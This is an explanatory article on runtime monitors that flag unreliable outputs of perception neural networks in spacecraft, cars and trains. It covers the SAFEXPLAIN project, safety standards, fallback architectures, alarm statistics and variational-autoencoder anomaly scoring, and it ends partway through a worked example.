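# Runtime detection of anomalies and faults in neural networks for spacecraft, cars and trains

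## Why neural networks in vehicles need watching while they run

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers now use neural networks to interpret camera images in spacecraft, cars and trains, where a wrong interpretation can destroy equipment or kill people. Nobody can show in advance that a network will interpret every image correctly, so many designs add a supervisor, a component that monitors the network while it runs and signals when its output should not be relied on. Other names for it include runtime monitor, safety monitor and safety cage.

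The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project on such systems with six partners, from October 2022 to September 2025. *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, in the European Union's research database CORDIS, lists the project's case studies on spacecraft (led by the company AIKO), cars (NAVINFO) and railways (the research centre IKERLAN).

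In the space case, a spacecraft approaches another satellite without a human pilot. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes a network that receives grayscale camera images and outputs the target's position and orientation, or pose. AIoDP's *Towards safely automating space mission operations* (2023), a note published on a European platform for AI research, lists the difficulties with these images: low resolution, changing light, sensor noise and backgrounds that may contain empty space, the Earth or other objects in orbit. The guidance and control system uses the pose, so an error at close range can cause a thrust in the wrong direction and then a collision.

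For cars, the most fully documented example is SMIRK, a demonstrator of pedestrian emergency braking that runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built it and published its complete safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from impact, the current camera image goes to a detection network, which outputs a box around each presumed pedestrian and a confidence score. The car may kill a pedestrian whom the network misses. If the network labels a traffic cone as a pedestrian, the car brakes at full force for nothing, which Borg and colleagues also rate as potentially fatal. They note that a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract this "ghost braking". SAFEXPLAIN's own car function also estimates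 the distance of road users and predicts their paths, according to AIoDP's *Enabling self-driving cars to use advanced-AI functionalities safely* (2023).

A driverless train has no driver to compensate when its neural network fails to detect a person or obstacle. In *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) say that driverless operation on open track requires automatic detection of obstacles, especially people, in the danger zone ahead. In the SAFEXPLAIN railway case, outlined in AIoDP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023), a neural network uses images to locate people and obstacles on the track and at the train doors. If it misses someone, the train may hit them or a door may injure them. A false detection stops the train unnecessarily, and a line where this happens often is hardly usable.

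### Why testing before release is not enough

Testers can check each function of conventional software against a specification, but a perception network is specified largely by examples, because no one can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) add that engineers can rarely trace an output back to a reason and that the space of possible inputs is too large to validate. A single SMIRK camera frame has 752 by 480 pixels, or about 361,000 values even in grayscale, so any test set covers only a tiny fraction of the images the camera could produce.

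A test result is therefore a statistic about a sample, and the network always makes some errors on that sample. The requirements for SMIRK allow the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues compensate by requiring that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, the network miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. This helps if the misses are scattered, but much less if the network has trouble with something like an unusual coat, since the coat is still there in the next frame.

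Nor does the network give a reliable sign of its own errors. Many classifiers end in a softmax function, which turns the raw scores for the classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$\sigma(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here x_i is the raw score for class i, and the sum runs over all classes. Although the result looks like a probability, it only compares the available classes with each other, and these usually don't include "none of these". Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, it returned a digit with a score between 0.95 and 1. This is a toy task with an extreme mismatch between training and test images, but Ferreira and colleagues list over-confidence as a general problem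 of neural networks.

Engineers can count a neural network's mistakes during a test because they have the correct answers, but no such answers exist on the road or in orbit, so a supervisor has to infer mistakes indirectly. Cheng and colleagues describe the available clues: disagreement with another sensor, a result that violates the laws of physics, an implausible change from one frame to the next, or unusual activity inside the network. The supervisor also has little time, since a car travelling at 70 km/h with a camera running at 10 frames per second moves almost two metres between images.

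### What can go wrong

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. If a bit flips in the memory that holds a network's weights, the flipped bit is a fault. A wrong distance that the network then computes is an error, and if the brakes stay off because of it, the system has failed. Many errors never cause a failure, and a fault can lie dormant, for example in a weight that the current calculation does not use. A supervisor is meant to catch an error before it leads to a failure.

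The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, such as lighting, speed and weather, in which a system is meant to work. Borg and colleagues kept theirs deliberately small:

- a rural single-lane asphalt road with clear markings and no other traffic;
- a top speed of 70 km/h;
- at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h;
- clear daytime weather with the sun overhead.

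Few real systems can be limited to such a narrow domain, and the description of a wider one soon becomes incomplete. Cheng and colleagues observe that the ODD of a complex autonomous system is often defined only implicitly, by the data its developers happened to collect.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data on which the network was trained, but it may still be inside the operational design domain (ODD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) shows this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside this detector's ODD, but the network may also fail to learn a rare European sign, which is inside the ODD, if only a handful of training images contain it. The training settings that developers choose for the best overall score may also leave the network unable to recognise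 a particular sign. More data would not necessarily fix this weakness, because it comes from the model and the way it learned.

It is useful to distinguish three problems when designing a supervisor. The first is an unfamiliar input. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the first 18 months of SAFEXPLAIN, gives the example of a dog appearing before a system trained only on people. The second is a familiar input that the network still gets wrong. The third is an equipment fault, such as a camera with defective pixels, a processor that corrupts a number, or an image that arrives too late.

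These problems overlap in practice. Ferreira and colleagues group sensor defects with fog and darkness because all of them change how an image looks but not what it shows. A noisy sensor may therefore set off a detector of unfamiliar inputs. A late frame, however, can look ordinary, so inspecting the image alone would not reveal the delay.

### What the safety standards require

The safety standards make a similar distinction between equipment that malfunctions and equipment that works as built but not well enough. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, developers must assess the hazards, assign an integrity level to each safety function and show that the function meets it. ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles and requires the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, a definition quoted in the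 seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019). The railway EN 5012x series (EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129) requires suppliers to manage reliability and safety throughout a system's life, develop software to a set integrity level and present a safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Manufacturers must look for triggering conditions, such as glare, that make a correctly built system behave hazardously, and must reduce the risk from known and unknown scenarios to an acceptable level.

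Neural networks fit the functional safety standards badly. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) noted that most of these standards did not recommend machine learning for safety-critical systems. According to CORDIS, the conflict arises because the standards demand deterministic software that engineers can verify with pass/fail tests, while deep learning is stochastic and depends on data. ISO 21448 comes closer to the problem because it covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, and a network that overlooks a pedestrian in low sun has usually not malfunctioned. But Borg and colleagues stress that such standards set only high-level requirements, and that each organisation has to work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it suffices.

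### Three kinds of monitor

The research communities that develop supervisors have worked largely in isolation and use different vocabularies. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) propose a common classification and try it on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

An ODD monitor checks whether the stated operating conditions hold, usually by applying fixed rules to data from other sensors. In the runway experiment, the monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach, such as a distance between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles and a roll angle of at most 10 degrees to either side. Engineers can verify such rules by conventional methods, which is a considerable advantage in certification.

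An OOD monitor measures how far an input lies from the training data, and can do so before the network runs. Dario and colleagues computed each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. The monitor rejected an image if any of these four values fell among the most extreme in the training set, such as the outer 1%.

An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks a neural network's internal values or outputs for abnormal behaviour. The "model scope" is the set of inputs on which that network is correct. Nobody can determine this set exactly, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible image. The monitor in the experiment recorded the ranges of last-layer values that accompanied correct detections during training, and raised an alarm when a new detection's values fell outside those ranges.

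This use of the terms differs from common practice. Many methods that their inventors call OOD detectors read the network's internal features. Dario and colleagues class these as OMS monitors because an unusual internal value may come from either a strange image or the network misreading an ordinary one.

The experiment supports the view that these monitors serve different purposes. With the strongest noise added, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the OMS monitor correctly rejected fewer than 5%. On the unaltered images, the OMS monitor caught about as many errors as the OOD monitor, with less than half as many false alarms.

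The classification starts from the input data, so it does not cover every equipment fault. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that some failures stem from faults with no counterpart in that data. An OMS monitor may detect the effect of a corrupted weight, but detecting a late frame requires a timing check. The vehicle must also respond to an alarm, and the surrounding architecture determines how it reaches a safe state, in which the hazard is under control.

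### Counting alarms

To judge a supervisor, one has to count its correct and incorrect alarms. Dario and colleagues ran all three monitors in series on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were new to the network. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, placed the box too inaccurately or reported a runway where there was none. Multiplying their published rates by the number of images gives approximately these counts:

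| | Network wrong | Network right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 215 | 688 | 903 |
| No alarm | 232 | 1,077 | 1,309 |
| Total | 447 | 1,765 | 2,212 |

The detection rate is the share of true anomalies that raise an alarm. If an anomaly is an image that the network gets wrong, the detection rate is 215 out of 447, or 48%, and the miss rate is the other 52%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, here 688 out of 1,765, or 39%. Precision is the share of alarms that are raised by true anomalies, here 215 out of 903, or 24%.

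Roughly three in four alarms were for images that the network had read correctly. This figure somewhat understates how well the ODD monitor works, because the monitor is meant to reject approaches outside the stated limits even when the network finds the runway. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that interrupt the system this often are not ready for safety-critical use.

All of these figures depend on where the designer sets the alarm threshold. Many supervisors produce a continuous anomaly score, and lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also causes more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than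 a randomly chosen normal case. Suppose two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two normal cases score 0.5 and 0.1. The anomaly scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC can't be calculated from the table above, which records alarms rather than scores, and an operator can't tell from a high AUROC alone how often false alarms will stop the train.

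## How a supervisor is connected to the system and what an alarm does

An alarm has no effect until another component acts on it. SAFEXPLAIN's engineers used the same kinds of software block for spacecraft, cars and trains, so the project is a convenient example of where an alarm goes and what it changes.

### One camera frame through the SAFEXPLAIN architecture

The project's Core Demo is a small demonstrator whose blocks developers can replace to suit another application. insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) lists blocks for inference (running the neural network), supervision and diagnostics. The software that SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released also supports a decision function and a safety control block. The jobs of these blocks imply roughly this flow of data:

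| Block | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The camera frame | Detected objects, or the target's pose |
| Supervision | The frame, the network's output and sometimes its internal values | A judgement on whether to trust the output |
| Diagnostics and monitoring | Timestamps, signs of life and error reports from sensors, software and processor | Fault reports |
| Decision function | The network's output, the supervisor's judgement and data from other sources | A proposed action |
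| Safety control | The proposed action and the fault reports | That action, or a safer one |

SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes the car version, which runs in the driving simulator CARLA. A bridge program passes a frame from the simulator to a perception node, which detects lanes and objects, such as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. A supervision node checks the quality of the perception and monitors for anomalies. A decision node applies fixed rules to the available information to select a warning or braking, and a controller converts the selection into commands for the simulated car. Another node displays the detections, warnings and system status on screen for the developers.

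In this design the alarm is another input to the decision node and does not operate the brakes itself. It can change which rule the node applies. For example, the car might brake fully for a trusted detection but only slow down for a doubtful one until a second sensor confirms it.

The right response to an alarm also depends on its cause. Besides unfamiliar inputs and errors on familiar ones, CORDIS gives a third reason for distrusting a prediction in SAFEXPLAIN: the input may contain too little information, as when objects overlap. Two overlapping pedestrians may separate within a few frames, so waiting briefly can resolve the doubt, but it doesn't help much if the network has never learned the object.

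Diagnostics cover problems that image supervision cannot, such as late frames. If the frame with the pedestrian arrives 0.3 seconds late, a car travelling at 70 km/h is already almost 6 metres closer than it appears in the frame. In the space case, AIKO included delayed frames in the test conditions, while the safety control block continuously assessed whether docking was still feasible. Frames in that system help determine whether to continue or abandon the approach.

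These blocks run on middleware, a software layer between the operating system and the application. SAFEXPLAIN's middleware uses ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. In the car demonstrator, state, lifecycle and health managers control the nodes. In robot software, a lifecycle manager usually configures, activates and shuts down nodes in a set order, so that the controller cannot start driving before the supervisor is running. A health manager checks that each node still responds. A state manager tracks the system's operating mode, such as normal or degraded, so that all nodes act on the same one. These managers establish only that the components are working, and leave it to those components to determine whether a detected pedestrian is real.

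### How much authority the network has

The same alarm can be a minor annoyance or the last defence against a collision, depending on what the network is allowed to decide. The SAFEXPLAIN project defined a set of safety patterns, which are reusable architectures for recurring safety problems with deep learning. CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI* lists the deliverable that defines them as *DL safety architectural patterns and platform*. The project's architectures suit different integrity levels, which its progress report on CORDIS relates to three cases: the machine-learning software may provide complementary safety-related information, intervene in the management of safety, or implement the safety function itself.

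When the network only adds information, a conventional function can keep the vehicle safe without it. The supervisor has to mark or withhold doubtful information. If the supervisor misses an error, the vehicle loses some of the network's benefit, but the conventional function still protects it, provided that nobody has come to depend on the extra information.

When the network influences the safety decision, for instance by allowing a spacecraft to continue its approach, the supervisor must be able to remove that influence in time. The decision function also needs a tested rule for operating without the network. AIKO built the space case to the project's Safety Pattern 2, which combines redundancy, diagnostics and supervision. According to insideHPC, the network in the docking demonstration partially affects the decision but does not dominate it, which fits this middle case.

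When the network performs the safety function, any dangerous error that the supervisor misses can cause a failure. In the runway experiment described earlier, the network was wrong and none of the three monitors raised an alarm on 232 of 2,212 images, more than one in ten. That rate might be tolerable for a display that a pilot can ignore, but not for a system that lands the aircraft. A network in that role therefore needs further protection, such as a second computation of the same result. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center offers software that runs AI models redundantly, with deliberate differences between the runs, so that one hardware fault or wrong prediction is less likely to cause a failure.

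The level of authority depends on the function rather than the industry. In the railway case AIoDP describes, deep learning and conventional safety software together implement the function that protects people from the train and its doors. According to insideHPC, the railway version of the Core Demo has the more modest task of finding anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics.

An international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, offers a finer scale. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It has six usage levels:

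- A1: the AI is part of a safety-related system and can make automated decisions.
- A2: the AI is part of such a system but cannot make these decisions, for example because it only performs diagnostics.
- B1 and B2: engineers use the AI only during development, with the same distinction about automated decisions.
- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act.
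- D: the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designers have separated the two sufficiently.

SAFEXPLAIN's lowest case resembles level C, its highest is A1, and its middle case has no exact counterpart. Because a supervisor performs diagnostics, one that is itself a neural network can fall under A2 and need its own safety evidence. TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes by how far known methods can show it to be safe, and says deep learning models are expected to fall mostly into the second or third. It gives no adequate method for the third class at any level except D.

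This gives designers a strong reason to aim for level D. For example, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) presents a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen spreads and shows the result to operators. Its designers claim level D because an independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic performs the safety function. The claim is debatable, because if the forecast leads operators to act earlier or later, the shutdown system has to step in less or more often, which is the example TR 5469 gives for level C.

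### Switching to a conventional channel

In an older and simpler arrangement, the supervisor can switch control away from the neural network. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, proposed that a supervisor compare each input with the training data and, when the input is too unfamiliar, redirect execution to a "safe-track" that contains no machine learning. Engineers can develop and certify this track by established methods. The paper cites a precedent from industrial control, in which Englund and Verikas compared the predicted output of a process with the measured output. When the two differed too much, a traditional controller took over from the neural one and brought the process back into the desired range.

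This design is attractive because the most demanding safety requirements fall on the simpler parts. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a 2025 case study, applies a related idea to a network that estimates a battery's state of charge. A conventional monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before it leads to thermal runaway, a self-accelerating overheating of the battery. The monitor only has to detect whether the battery is approaching a dangerous condition, so it does not need the correct charge value.

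Perception has no such convenient measurement. If a conventional program could find pedestrians in images as well as the network does, the network would be unnecessary, so the fallback channel usually does less. It may follow the last trusted path while braking, or rely on a radar that detects an object without identifying it. Knowing when to switch to the fallback is also difficult. According to the 2023 analysis *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, a complete loss of function is likely to be easier to notice than a wrong output that looks normal. To catch such an output, either the monitor must model well enough how the function's outputs depend on its inputs, or the function must report its own errors, and neural networks do neither well.

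In SAFEXPLAIN's middle case, the decision function can give a doubtful detection less weight instead of having to accept it fully or discard it. A single switch is easier to test because it has only two positions. Each level of trust added to a decision function gives engineers more combinations to check.

TR 5469 also describes a supervisor that limits the network's commands to a safe range instead of switching channels. This is one meaning of "safety cage". The limits are hard to set. If they are too tight, the network's commands merely follow the limiter, and the vehicle gains nothing from the network. Fixed limits also don't account for the vehicle's motion. A command to keep the current speed is harmless on an empty road but not 20 metres from a wall.

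For any moving vehicle, the supervisor has to raise the alarm while the safe state is still within reach. A car with speed v, total reaction time t and braking deceleration a needs a stopping distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, needs about 54 metres to stop. It will hit an obstacle 45 metres ahead even if the alarm raised at that distance is correct.

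### What a car, a train and a spacecraft can do

After an alarm, a car can brake, hand control to a driver or continue at reduced speed to a place where it can stop. Handing over is slow, and the system must keep driving safely in the meantime. If a driver who has been looking elsewhere needs five seconds to understand the situation, a car at 100 km/h travels 139 metres in that time. Braking is fast but may cause a rear-end collision, and a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard. In an emergency-braking system such as SMIRK, a human is already driving and can still react to a real pedestrian, so the sensible response to an alarm may be to cancel the braking. Cancelling it in a driverless car would leave nobody to brake.

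A train's safe state is usually standing still, but trains take a long time to stop. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, a train travelling at 100 km/h needs about 386 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. If it starts braking 200 metres from a person, it reaches that point at almost 70 km/h. The train should therefore slow down as soon as the supervisor's alarm indicates that its vision is unreliable, rather than wait for an obstacle to appear. It should slow until it can stop within the distance at which its vision still works well. If that distance is 50 metres, the train can travel at no more than 36 km/h with the same braking.

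Unnecessary stops can also hurt people. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, and passengers who lose patience on a train halted between stations may climb down onto the tracks. A stop in a tunnel makes evacuation harder if there is a fire. The trade-off is much easier at a platform, because a train already standing there can keep its doors open and wait for someone to investigate.

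A spacecraft cannot brake to a stop as a car or train can. If it switches off its engine during an approach, it keeps moving towards the target. Even if it cancels that motion, the two craft drift apart or together unless they share the same orbit. A spacecraft on a circular orbit 10 metres lower than its target gains about 94 metres on it with each revolution, since the gain is 3π times the difference in height. Holding position therefore requires repeated thrusts and a reliable measurement of where the target is.

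This creates a problem if the alarm concerns the camera network, which supplies that measurement. The spacecraft then needs either another sensor, such as a laser rangefinder, or a precalculated retreat manoeuvre that works from the last trusted position. Mission planners can also reduce the risk by choosing an approach path on which a spacecraft that loses all thrust will drift past the target. An unnecessary retreat uses propellant and may make the mission miss the best lighting for docking. At very close range, the exhaust can also push or contaminate the target, and a retreat based on a wrong pose estimate can cause a collision.

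### Filtering alarms, and the time it costs

Because unnecessary interventions are harmful, designers often require an alarm to persist before the vehicle reacts. Suppose a supervisor checks 10 frames per second and wrongly flags 1% of normal frames. Acting on every alarm would cause an unnecessary intervention every ten seconds on average. Requiring three consecutive alarms would delay the reaction by 0.2 seconds, during which a car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 5.6 metres.

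This delay matters because a car sheds much of its speed in the last metres of braking. If a car that would have stopped just short of a pedestrian at a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared starts braking 5.6 metres later, it hits the pedestrian at about 34 km/h. A train at the same initial speed, with the weaker brakes assumed above, would hit at 12 km/h. A spacecraft closing at 10 centimetres per second would move only 2 centimetres during the delay, so it can tolerate a much longer filter.

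The benefit depends on whether errors in successive frames are independent. If they are, the chance that three particular frames all cause false alarms is 0.01 cubed, or one in a million, and the car would brake for nothing about once in 28 hours of driving. But successive frames show nearly the same scene. Suppose 1% of normal frames still cause false alarms, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The alarms then come in runs of five frames on average, with a new run about every 50 seconds. Since 64% of these runs reach a third frame, the car brakes for nothing about every 78 seconds. Both calculations use the same false-alarm rate per frame, so an engineer cannot predict how well a filter will work from that rate alone.

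A filter also delays true alarms by more than 0.2 seconds if the supervisor sometimes misses the anomaly. With a detection rate of 90% per frame and independent misses, the third consecutive alarm comes on average 0.26 seconds after the first alarm. With a detection rate of 50%, the average delay grows to 1.2 seconds, or 33 metres at 100 km/h. The filter therefore adds the most delay when the supervisor is weak, which is also when designers are most likely to want one.

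Designers can relax the rule to accept any three alarms within five frames. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes this M-of-N principle for combining several sources of information, and it also works for successive frames. At a per-frame detection rate of 90%, the relaxed rule catches 99% of anomalies within five frames, compared with 87% for three alarms in a row, but independent false alarms get through about three times as often.

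Some alarms should be filtered less than others. If the camera has stopped sending images, waiting for three more missing frames adds little information. The response can also be gradual. A first alarm might prepare the brakes or ease off the accelerator, and only a persistent one would cause a full stop. Control should return to the network more slowly than it was withdrawn, so that the vehicle does not alternate between braking and accelerating at the edge of a fog bank.

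### When the supervisor fails

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) justifies using a monitor partly on the grounds that it limits how much of the system needs a high degree of trust. In this argument, guards in the monitor check a machine-learning component for signs of failure or of operation outside its intended environment. The monitor, rather than the component, then needs the high degree of trust.

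A supervisor can fail by raising constant alarms, which people will notice quickly, or by raising none, which looks like normal operation. The usual protection against the second failure is a heartbeat, a signal that the supervisor must send at regular intervals. The vehicle treats a missing signal as an alarm. But a heartbeat proves only that the program is running, and a supervisor with a corrupted threshold can keep sending it on time for years. Engineers can catch some of these cases by occasionally giving the supervisor a known anomaly and checking that it raises an alarm.

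Even a working supervisor may miss the very errors for which it is needed. The chance that the network is wrong and the supervisor silent is

$$P(\text{wrong and silent}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{silent} \mid \text{wrong})$$

where the last term is the supervisor's miss rate on the network's own errors. Suppose that the network is wrong on 1% of frames. If the supervisor misses 10% of these errors, 0.1% of all frames are dangerous. If fog misleads both components and the supervisor misses 80% of them, the figure is 0.8%, and the supervisor has removed only a fifth of the danger. For this reason, TR 5469 calls for designers to consider how independent the monitor is when they build it with AI too. One of its examples, a smaller network that learns from the main network's outputs, may inherit the main network's blind spots.

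If the network and its supervisor share a processor, memory or power supply, one fault can also stop both, and a network that takes too much processing time can delay the supervisor's alarm. AIKO ran the space demonstration on a single compact computer, an NVIDIA Orin AGX. Faults can also spread through the operating system. ROS 2 usually runs on Linux, and NVIDIA (2025) notes in slides on qualifying Linux for safety use that all components of the Linux kernel share one address space and equal privileges, which limits fault isolation.

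Engineers can reduce this dependence with a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems side by side and can keep the network in one partition and the safety functions in another. Separate hardware provides more independence. For its IGX industrial platform, NVIDIA (2026) lists a "functional safety island" on the main chip, a safety microcontroller that receives error reports, and heartbeat checks at several layers. The hydrogen system has even greater separation, because its emergency shutdown does not depend on the AI or its monitors. A car or spacecraft that relies on a network for vision can seldom achieve that degree of separation. In a car, for example, a separate microcontroller can apply the brakes when the main computer stops responding, but it cannot detect pedestrians.

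## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The simplest supervisor is an ODD monitor. For SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking demonstrator, it could read the speedometer, a rain sensor and a light sensor, and raise an alarm above 70 km/h, in rain or at dusk. This check takes almost no computing time, but its quality depends on how well the ODD's boundaries are described.

### Boundaries from experts and boundaries from data

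Experts usually write the ODD early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into a list of parameters with permitted ranges and a set of relations between the parameters. The ranges are often fairly obvious, but the relations are much harder to write down. For example, a speed of 70 km/h and a bend with a radius of 30 metres may each be within the permitted range, but together they require a sideways acceleration of about 12.6 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can supply. A monitor that checks each range separately would accept this combination.

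Christensen and colleagues therefore derive the boundary from recorded operating conditions. An obvious way to do this is to draw the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the records. But real data often have holes, such as combinations of altitude and speed that an aircraft cannot fly, and the hull includes them. Their own method places a bell-shaped function around each record. The function equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the method combines the values α_i(x) of all N functions into one affinity:

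$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two nearby records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others contribute almost nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. The bells are wider where records lie close together and narrower around isolated records, so one stray record adds only a small area to the ODD. If engineers also have examples of forbidden conditions, the algorithm narrows the most influential bells until the affinity at each example falls below a limit.

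Christensen and colleagues tried the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They excluded one region of flight conditions from the data and then tested points from that region. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of these points, while the new method wrongly accepted 4.2%. The new method's figure fell to 0.55% once it had received examples from the region as forbidden conditions.

The method also rejects many valid conditions. In a further test, with a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of normal records, it recognised only 59% of the test conditions inside the known ODD of the system's vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recorded data left large areas of the ODD empty. The basic version must also evaluate every bell for each new condition, and the vertical part has 622,110 bells.

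A boundary drawn from data shows where records exist, not where the system is safe. If the recorded drivers often drove too fast in fog, the resulting ODD will include fast driving in fog. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and present their method as a supplement to expert judgement.

Even a perfect boundary covers only the listed parameters. A pedestrian who crosses SMIRK's road under an open umbrella on a sunny day meets every stated condition, but the training images may contain no umbrellas. Ferreira and colleagues give similar examples, such as a truck lying on its side, or winter clothing when a pedestrian detector was trained in summer. The mix of familiar scenes can also change, and Hodge and colleagues list causes such as a camera mount that loosens with age, more fog than the designers expected, and training data that lack dangerous situations because these are costly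 to record. Ordinary vehicle sensors don't measure most of these things, so a supervisor has to examine the image itself.

### How a variational autoencoder scores an image

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called a code, and then rebuilds the image from it. The code is too short to describe every possible image, so training favours whatever the training images have in common. An unfamiliar image should then come back distorted. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds some randomness to this process, which has three steps:

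1. Encoding: the encoder reads the image x and outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for each number j in the code.
2. Sampling: the program draws a random number ε_j from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computes z_j = μ_j + σ_jε_j.
3. Decoding: the decoder turns the sampled code z into a rebuilt image x̂.

The training loss follows from an assumption about how images arise. In the model, a code z comes from the standard normal distribution p(z), and the decoder turns it into an image with some random pixel noise, p(x|z). A good model gives the training images a high probability p(x), but calculating this exactly would require averaging over all possible codes. The encoder supplies a distribution q(z|x) that concentrates on plausible codes for the image, which gives a lower bound:

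$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

The first term on the right is high when the sampled codes lead back to the original image. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it is zero only if the two are identical. Training raises the bound by minimising its negative. If the pixel noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s, that negative is, apart from a constant and averaged over the sampled codes:

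$$L = \underbrace{\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_i (x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\right)}_{\text{Kullback–Leibler divergence}}$$

The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt pixels. Minimising this error alone would push the encoder to shrink every σ_j to almost zero and scatter the codes far apart, which would let the VAE memorise the training images. The divergence penalises both and so keeps the codes close together and somewhat blurred, which means neighbouring codes have to produce similar images.

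After training, the weights stay fixed, and the supervisor uses the reconstruction error, the divergence or both as an anomaly score. It can skip the random step and decode the mean. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) does this with images from a train camera. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, a slide presentation, instead describes drawing several codes for each input, which exposes the decoder to variations of that input but requires one decoding per code.

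A camera with four pixels, two above and two below, can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose its training images come from a railway line. By day the sky is bright and the track is dark, but at night the headlights make the track brighter than the sky. The VAE has learned a one-number code z. Its decoder gives both upper pixels the value 0.5 + 0.3z and both lower pixels 0.5 − 0.3z, so daytime codes lie near 1 and night-time codes near −1. The encoder always outputs σ = 0.5, s is 0.1, and the supervisor decodes the mean.

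| | Ordinary day image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels (upper two; lower two) | 0.9, 0.8; 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.2; 0.1, 0.8 |
| Mean of the code | 1 | 0 |
| Rebuilt pixels | 0.8, 0.8; 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Reconstruction term | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Divergence term | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Total | 1.82 | 25.32 |

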